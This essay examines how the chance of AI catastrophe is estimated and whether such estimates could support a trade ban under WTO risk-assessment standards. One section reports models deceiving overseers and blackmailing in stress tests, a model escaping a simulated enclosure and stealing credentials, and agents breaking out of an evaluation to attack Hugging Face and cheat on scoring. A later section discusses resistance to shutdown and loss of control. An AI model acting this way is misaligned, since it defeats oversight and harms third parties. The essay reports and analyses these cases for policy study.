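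The Institute's newer project, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and, in the first three rounds, wrote 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. It attributes about half of the variation in those forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. So a reader who knew which expert to trust would still be left with considerable doubt.

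Panel results are easy to misread. The first report presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. A correction, welcomed in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, makes clear that the average expert expected 23% of the panellists to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% would say so, the chance of a majority doing so would be zero. In late spring 2026 the Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The Bloomberg article that discusses this work, which appears in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, says AI will "probably not" kill us all but calls the odds worryingly high.

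A study announced by MIT Sloan (2026) in June used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 categories of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But "catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (one bad hurricane can cost $100 billion), or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, their estimates fell for every risk, and only five stayed above 10%.

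### Arguments in steps

A number is easier to examine when its author shows how it arose. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke one route to catastrophe into six claims about the years up to 2070. He estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
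2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

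Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Readers can see where they disagree with Carlsmith, but the product is very sensitive to the probabilities they choose. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five claims gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives about 2%. Hardly anyone could say whether 40% or 50% is right for the third claim. When his reviewers put in their own numbers, the results ran from less than one in a million to more than three in four.

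Breaking the argument into a chain of steps can also mislead. Long chains tend to produce low overall probabilities, because people hesitate to assign 95% to any step, even when the earlier steps make it almost certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects catastrophe, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's chain also covers only power-seeking AI, so it leaves out other risks, such as a terrorist using a model to make a virus. But errors can run in either direction, because an unnoticed optimistic or pessimistic assumption can affect several steps at once and compound.

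Later work has mostly described how an AI catastrophe could happen without estimating how likely it is. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that people usually describe the risk of extinction vaguely, with few concrete steps from today's systems to disaster. He maps pathways for six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and sudden or gradual loss of control. In his pathway for biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass death. He notes that financial risk models commonly use probability distributions, while AI risk managers put less emphasis on figures.

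Chin classifies the weapons route as linear, meaning that one step leads to the next. Estimates for each step can therefore be multiplied together. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people a decade try to make a pathogen and AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. The expected number of successes would rise from one in a hundred years to one in ten. Criminologists could study how many people try, and laboratory trials could measure how much AI helps. A gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over one decision after another, has no such sequence of steps whose estimates could be multiplied.

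For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined three possible means of extinction (nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate) and tried to establish that none could work. They found all three extremely difficult but could not rule any of them out, and they did not estimate a probability. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs, cites both this study and Grace's 2023 survey. The first edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others likely, and others a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. It did not combine these views into a single figure.

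### What AI systems do in tests

AI companies and outside evaluators also test models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised behaviour. Financial Express describes results from Anthropic in which models deceived their overseers in stress tests and resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces. In another, a model that had learned in training to exploit flaws in its reward system later broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. The article notes that these were controlled experiments and don't show that today's systems can escape into the real world.

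In one cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, though, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania's summary of the investigation by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

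The share of agents that turned to hacking, 700 of 1,200 or 58%, is not a reliable estimate of how often AI agents do so in general. The agents were in contact with each other, so this was closer to one event than to 1,200 separate ones. It also happened in a test of hacking, which is not typical of what agents do, and a test designed to provoke bad behaviour measures how often that behaviour occurs under provocation.

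A low rate in tests can also mislead because it leaves out the amount of use, which is why a "negligible" chance per apple was so misleading in Australia. If a model did something dangerous in one session in a million, testers who ran 10,000 sessions would probably see nothing, but with a billion sessions a day it would happen about a thousand times a day.

Even an accurate count of dangerous actions would not give the probability of catastrophe, which also requires that the system be capable of enormous damage, that people fail to notice or stop it, and that the damage be permanent. The July attack is some evidence of how AI agents can get past the barriers meant to contain them, but much weaker evidence of whether they could resist a government trying to switch them off. There have been no cases of that, so tests provide their best evidence on the early steps of an argument like Carlsmith's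 and their weakest on the fifth.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the questions are set side by side.

| Who gave the estimate | What would happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
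| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| MIT and Queensland panel | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | 2030 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Hubinger | Death of all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |

Differences in wording can't explain all of the variation between the estimates. The event Hubinger considers is the hardest to bring about and he allows little time for it, yet his estimate is among the highest. The specialists and superforecasters answered the same question, and their estimates still differed eightfold.

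Estimates also differ because people make different assumptions about what everybody else will do. Suppose somebody believes that AI would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervened, that governments and companies have a 75% chance of acting in time, and that acting would cut the risk to 4%. The overall risk is then 25% × 40% + 75% × 4%, or 13%. This person could honestly answer "40%" or "13%", depending on how they understood the question. One of Hanania's readers makes a similar point, that some optimistic forecasters probably assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. It would then be perverse to cite their forecasts as a reason not to ban or restrict it.

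The remaining disagreement is about the starting point. The sceptics tend to begin with how rarely anything comes close to wiping out humanity, and they want strong evidence before moving far from that rate. The worried group tends to begin with the prospect of building something smarter than people, which has no precedent, and asks why it should go well. In the 22-person study, nothing that either side expected to learn by 2030 seemed likely to settle this.

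### Are the probabilities worth anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They describe three ways to justify a probability: counting past cases, as insurers do with car accidents; calculating from well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to predict an asteroid's path; and personal judgement. For AI extinction there are no past cases and no tested theory, so only judgement is left, and they regard the resulting numbers as feelings made to look like measurements.

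Good track records are limited evidence that forecasters can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because those records come from other kinds of event. Small probabilities are also very hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance. If that estimate is right, there is about a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance is 0.1% each, there is about a 90% chance that none happens. Seeing no events in 100 cases would therefore barely distinguish a good estimate from one that is ten times too high, and extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be checked even this way.

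Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones, instead of acting on any single one.

Grace replies in her FAQ that her surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, whatever the exact figures are worth. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that hurries a technology along or restricts it is betting on some view of the danger. The guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people, she says, are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She accepts that the figures are rough and says the right response is often to do more analysis, not to act on the exact number.

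The two positions are closer than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify an estimate of 10% over one of 3%, and Grace doesn't claim otherwise. But following Narayanan and Kapoor's advice requires knowing how wide the range of estimates is, and the surveys and tournaments are the main evidence on that. If a serious estimate could be as high as 10%, a policy that fits the whole range has to address a risk of that size.

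Much of the disagreement may not matter. Another of Hanania's readers thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for nearly the same response, which is to try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That seems right, and it applies to most of the gap between Hubinger, Carlsmith and the median researcher. It doesn't apply to the gap between any of them and the people in Karger's experiment who answered in the form "1 in X". If the true chance were one in several million, many costly precautions would be hard to justify, and no survey so far has shown which question format gives more accurate answers.

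## Would AI catastrophe arguments count as an assessment of an ascertainable risk?

Suppose a government fears an AI catastrophe and bars its residents from using any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities. All the models above that level come from abroad, and one of their developers objects. Quarantine law probably wouldn't govern the dispute, but a reviewer can apply the standard from Australia–Salmon by analogy, treating the catastrophe as a disease that the models might bring in, and ask whether the government has assessed the risk. The answer would have no legal force, and it wouldn't settle whether the ban is wise, because a government can be right about a danger that it has assessed badly.

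### Three files

The government might support its ban with any of these:

- a statement by prominent experts that AI could cause human extinction
- a survey in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10%, together with the spread of answers
- a scenario assessment that follows one route to catastrophe, gives evidence for each step, and compares the risk under a ban, licensing and monitoring

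The statement resembles many real ones. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, telling the United Nations in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Katja Grace's team ran the survey in December 2024. The scenario assessment is invented, since nobody seems to have published one that does all of this for an AI catastrophe.

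| Question | Expert statement | Survey | Scenario assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it identify the harm? | Only the outcome | Only the outcome | Yes, with a route |
| Does it evaluate likelihood? | No | It gives figures without reasons | Yes, if there are reasons for each estimate |
| Does it compare likelihood under different measures? | No | No | Yes |
| Is it specific to the barred models? | No | No | Only if the cut-off matches the danger |
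| Does it document the reasoning? | No | Only how the team collected the answers | Yes |

The expert statement fails on likelihood. Its signatories may be highly qualified, but they declared only that extinction is possible, and the WTO's salmon ruling held that a finding of possibility is not enough. They also identified the harm poorly. Australia's rejected 1996 report named 24 diseases, whereas a reader of the statement can't tell whether the signatories fear an engineered virus or a system that nobody can switch off. Those dangers call for different precautions.

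The survey is more informative because the respondents gave numbers, but they were asked about future AI in general, with no date. Models just above the government's cut-off might account for nearly all of the risk they estimated or for none of it. Similarly, if Australia had asked 1,500 fish biologists how likely foreign salmon were to cause a disaster, and the median answer had been 10%, its quarantine service still wouldn't have known which disease the biologists had in mind, or whether they were thinking of whole fish or fillets.

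### Disagreement among experts

The developer will point out that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less. This would not defeat the government's case, because under EC–Hormones a government may rely on a minority view from qualified and respected sources.

In that ruling, the WTO Appellate Body referred to "qualified scientists who have investigated the particular issue at hand". Someone who publishes on image recognition is qualified in AI but may never have investigated whether it could cause a catastrophe. This wording would reduce the weight of many survey answers, whether the respondents were worried or relaxed.

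The government might add that the sceptics know less about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. That is weak evidence against the sceptics, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its safety. The reviewer would do better to follow the 2008 hormones ruling and ask whether the government's chosen experts have legitimate evidence and coherent reasoning. The right to rely on a minority view does little for a government that merely reports that experts disagree, without adopting a view and supporting it.

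### Small probabilities of enormous harm

The treaty sets no minimum probability, so the government would not lose just because the reviewer preferred the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. A much lower figure could also matter because the harm is so large. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) defines a "red line event" as one whose expected value would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI, and examines what happens if the regulator greatly overestimates its probability or severity. Extinction is so severe that almost any positive probability of it might reach the red line. If tiny probabilities count, somebody can justify any prohibition by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this general problem Pascal's mugging.

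*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking expert warnings about AI seriously, replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But the two sides disagree about those very probabilities. The requirement that a risk be ascertainable is a better defence, because it rules out disasters that nobody has evidence for, however large they would be.

### Figures without a study behind them

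*Big Bang, Low Bar* also argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative assessments. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without data from large statistical trials.

The comparison is useful, but it supports the scenario assessment more than the survey. The *Challenger* engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights and could explain why cold weather might make the seals fail. A manager who doubted them could have examined the seals, but a bare "10%" comes with no evidence to check. Dr Lucier's cancer estimate had the same problem, as do the figures of 10% to 25% that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have mentioned in interviews.

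That paper splits the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components, and its writers know of nobody who has asked experts to estimate them. A handful of reviewers gave probabilities for Joe Carlsmith's similar six-step argument. Grace's team has asked thousands of researchers, but for the probability of the catastrophe itself.

The survey's problem is more what the team asked than its reliance on opinion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends building a scenario that links a hazard to a harm, then estimating the steps, using expert judgement where data are lacking. An expert who estimates how often laboratories botch a certain procedure can cite cases, and a critic can cite others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly describes a scenario as an ordered chain from hazard to harm, including whether the safeguards along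 the way hold. Dr Wooldridge wanted much the same kind of analysis for salmon.

Researchers have done some of this for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first uses threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk with little or no use of AI. For each scenario, it estimates how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. It then estimates how much AI changes these figures. Nine cybersecurity experts used the Delphi method to make those estimates for one scenario. Language models produced estimates on a larger scale, and one expert checked them for implausible values.

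A reviewer could follow most of this. The estimates from language models would probably raise the most questions, because one expert can spot an implausible number but can hardly reconstruct the reasoning behind all the plausible ones. The study also concerns cyber misuse, not extinction, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes quantitative modelling of AI risk as still at an early stage.

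### Five steps at 5% to 30%

Suppose the government's assessors study one route to catastrophe, in which a group uses a barred model to make a pathogen. They want the chance that this happens within ten years if the government does nothing. They estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

1. A group in the country that wants to cause mass death tries to use such a model.
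2. The model gives it decisive help that it could not have found elsewhere.
3. The group makes a working pathogen.
4. It releases the pathogen before anyone stops it.
5. The outbreak kills at least a tenth of humanity.

In an invented example, assessors put each of five steps to catastrophe at between 5% and 30%. The chance of catastrophe is then between 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. The sixfold range at each step becomes a nearly 7,800-fold range overall.

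There is a good case that this range does not evaluate likelihood, because giving a range this wide is arguably the same as calling the chance unknown. On the scale that Australia used for New Zealand apples, it runs from "negligible" (3 in 10 million) to "very low" (1 in 400), covering the whole "extremely low" band in between. If the outbreak killed 800 million people, the expected number of deaths would be anywhere from 250 to about two million.

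There is also a good case that it does, because the assessors have set a ceiling on the probability, which is a statement about likelihood. The ceiling excludes a 10% chance of catastrophe by this route, which many survey respondents would presumably have considered possible. The developer can also challenge any step separately, for instance with a trial showing that the model helps no more than a textbook.

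The second answer seems right if the assessors can defend both ends of each range. For the first step, they might use police records of such groups. If they can only say that 5% to 30% felt about right, the first answer is right, and more arithmetic won't help. A reviewer would be suspicious that they chose the same range for five unrelated questions.

A simulation could narrow the result, but only by assuming that the steps are independent. If a program draws evenly and independently from each range, about nine results in ten fall between 1 in 65,000 and 1 in 1,900. Assessors who are too pessimistic about one step may well be too pessimistic about the others, which would make the extremes more likely than in the simulation.

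The result also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that estimates based on his premises are lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without all of them being true. That need not harm the government's case, since the salmon Panel thought one well-assessed disease could be enough.

### Which measure reduces the risk, and by how much?

Most published estimates don't show how much a particular measure would reduce the risk. A 10% chance of extinction might fall to 9% or to almost nothing if a government banned the most capable models, and the survey results don't show which. The MIT and Queensland panel came closer, because its experts estimated the risks again assuming cost-effective precautions. But those precautions were unspecified, so the estimates can't help a government choose between a ban and a licence.

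In the pathogen scenario, suppose monitoring by the supplier would halve both the chance that the model gives decisive help and the chance that the group releases the pathogen unhindered. Licensing, which would limit the models to vetted users, would cut the chance of decisive help to a tenth. A ban would cut it to a twentieth, because some people would get round the ban.

| Measure | Chance of catastrophe in ten years, all steps low | All steps high |
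|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 400 |
| Monitoring | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 1,600 |
| Licensing | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| Ban | 1 in 64 million | 1 in 8,000 |

These comparisons hold wherever the true risk lies within the range, and they can be enough for a decision. If a government accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000, monitoring is enough even in the worst case, so a ban would restrict trade more than necessary. If it accepts only 1 in 5,000, it needs the ban to stay within that limit in the worst case. If it accepts only 1 in 100,000, the range is too wide to help, because no measure is needed if the optimistic figures are right and even a ban is not enough if the pessimistic ones are.

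A ban on Canadian salmon protects Australian rivers, but a national ban on an AI model would not stop a virus made abroad with the same model from crossing the border. If 5% of the risk originates in the country, monitoring reduces the total risk by 3.75%, licensing by 4.5% and a ban by 4.75%. The ban would then reduce the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points more than licensing. The government could reply that other countries would copy its ban, or that developers would slow down if they lost a market. These claims may be true, but the assessors would need evidence for them too.

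The government must also justify its choice of cut-off. Leading AI companies have published frameworks that name capability levels at which they would take extra precautions, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that these thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capability, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too imprecise for consistent enforcement. A test score is more precise, but the government must still show that models above it give dangerous help and models below it don't. Australia's 450-gram limit on salmon cutlets failed because its analysis never explained why the limit was necessary.

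### Does expert concern already justify precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a duty to regulate AI because of the threat of extinction. They base their argument on human rights law and the precautionary principle, not on trade law. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Druzin and colleagues extend this principle to AI and argue that the alarm among leading experts meets the threshold, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

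It then turns to the right to life. The United Nations Human Rights Committee expects governments to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, which need not be imminent. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site near people's homes, before a threat has materialised. On this view, AI development is another such activity.

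The argument is strongest on timing. John McGinnis, a critic of regulating AI for existential risk, would wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that people may have only one chance to keep control of a superhuman system. They also point out that Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of the precautionary principle McGinnis relies on, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can assign.

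The article is weaker on what counts as a threat. Its abstract relies on a general agreement "that the risk is non-zero", but almost everything carries some risk, and EC–Hormones excluded this kind of doubt as theoretical uncertainty. The article also cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, but "could" again establishes only possibility. One of the authorities it cites offers a better standard. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required precaution where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", which is a lower bar than likelihood but still requires more than alarm.

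The legal status of the precautionary principle is also in doubt. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes that the Appellate Body in EC–Hormones found that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. They suggest that developers should have to understand the full dangers of their products before selling them, and that shifting the burden of proof to developers would be logical, but they concede that this shift lacks enough international support. A strict version would be as impossible to satisfy for AI as for food.

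Even if the whole argument succeeds, it does not justify the hypothetical ban, because the article deliberately leaves open what form regulation should take. A duty to act on AI could mean licensing or monitoring instead, and the Rio Declaration's reference to cost-effective measures suggests that someone must compare the options.

### Is the danger still theoretical?

The opposite view is that expert concern about AI catastrophe amounts only to theoretical uncertainty. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's version of this argument. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are not science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could make it go wrong. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly separates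 observable risks, such as job losses and bias, from speculative ones, such as extinction.

Andreessen demands more than the quarantine standard does, since a government may act on a small risk if ordinary evidence supports it. The contradiction he alleges is not a strong objection either, because a system can be very good at pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly. His point about testing is more serious, because people can test whether a model deceives its overseers or helps somebody make a pathogen, but not whether it would wipe out humanity.

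Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered that property's full scope and would generalise to the real world. They settled differences by majority vote.

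The review rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight properties. The evidence on replication was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned slightly against it. Situational awareness here means a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. None of the studies generalised well to real use. The review covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so it did not include the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which reduces some of the doubt about artificial tests.

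This is evidence of a danger, which is different from merely being unable to prove a product safe. But it concerns the early steps, and in Japan–Apples the risk was negligible largely because nobody had demonstrated the last step, a discarded apple infecting a tree. For loss of control, the undemonstrated step is from an agent that breaks out of a test to one that permanently defeats every attempt to stop it.

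The main argument for closing the gap is a theory that Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever a capable system's goal is, it will achieve more if it stays switched on and acquires resources, so it has a reason to resist control. A reviewer could not dismiss this merely because it isn't a laboratory result, since the WTO Appellate Body refused to confine risk assessment to laboratory methods. But the Appellate Body treated a purely theoretical account of hormone misuse as at best the beginning of an assessment.

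Uuk and colleagues reply that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties, and they want regulators to expect different evidence for different types of risk. The 2008 hormones ruling made a similar concession by accepting evidence from animals. But toxicologists have long experience of comparing rats with people, whereas nobody has yet compared a simulated AI escape with a real loss of control.

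The risk from AI-assisted pathogens is easier to ascertain than the risk from loss of control. Natural pandemics have already caused mass death, since the Black Death probably killed at least a third of Europe's people, and researchers can study the earlier steps. A reviewer might therefore accept that mass death from AI-assisted pathogens is an ascertainable risk, but find that extinction through loss of control is not one yet. The expert statement and the survey treat both as a single danger, which makes the better-supported pathogen risk harder to defend.

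### A lower standard, or a provisional ban

The government might ask the reviewer to apply the food definition, which requires an evaluation of the "potential" for harm. This would help the review by Uuk and colleagues, which does evaluate potential, at least for the properties it covers. Their review could not satisfy a test of likelihood, because they stress that plausibility in their sense is not a probability. The expert statement would still fail, because its signatories point to a potential harm without evaluating it.

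Meeting the lower standard would not be enough to justify the ban, however, because a food restriction must also be no stricter than needed to achieve the government's chosen level of protection. The developer would argue that licensing would achieve that level, and the government would again need to know how much protection each measure provides.

A provisional ban modelled on Article 5.7 looks more promising, at least for loss of control. The gaps that Uuk and colleagues found come close to the standard for insufficient evidence in Japan–Apples. The government could then act on the "available pertinent information", which may include other governments' measures and reports from international organisations. It could not easily take this route for the pathogen scenario, because a completed assessment of five steps suggests that the evidence was sufficient.

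In return, the WTO member must review the ban within a reasonable time. For AI, this should mean months rather than years, because a review published in October 2026 could cover only systems available up to mid-2025.

A ban may also make the missing evidence harder to collect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments insisting on strong evidence before acting can end up with less of it, because early transparency rules are one way to gather evidence. It quotes seventeen researchers on the other side of the debate who want a "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy". The two positions are compatible if thin evidence can justify monitoring but not a ban. If the government imposes a ban, it should at least exempt people who test the models, or it will have no new evidence when the review falls due.
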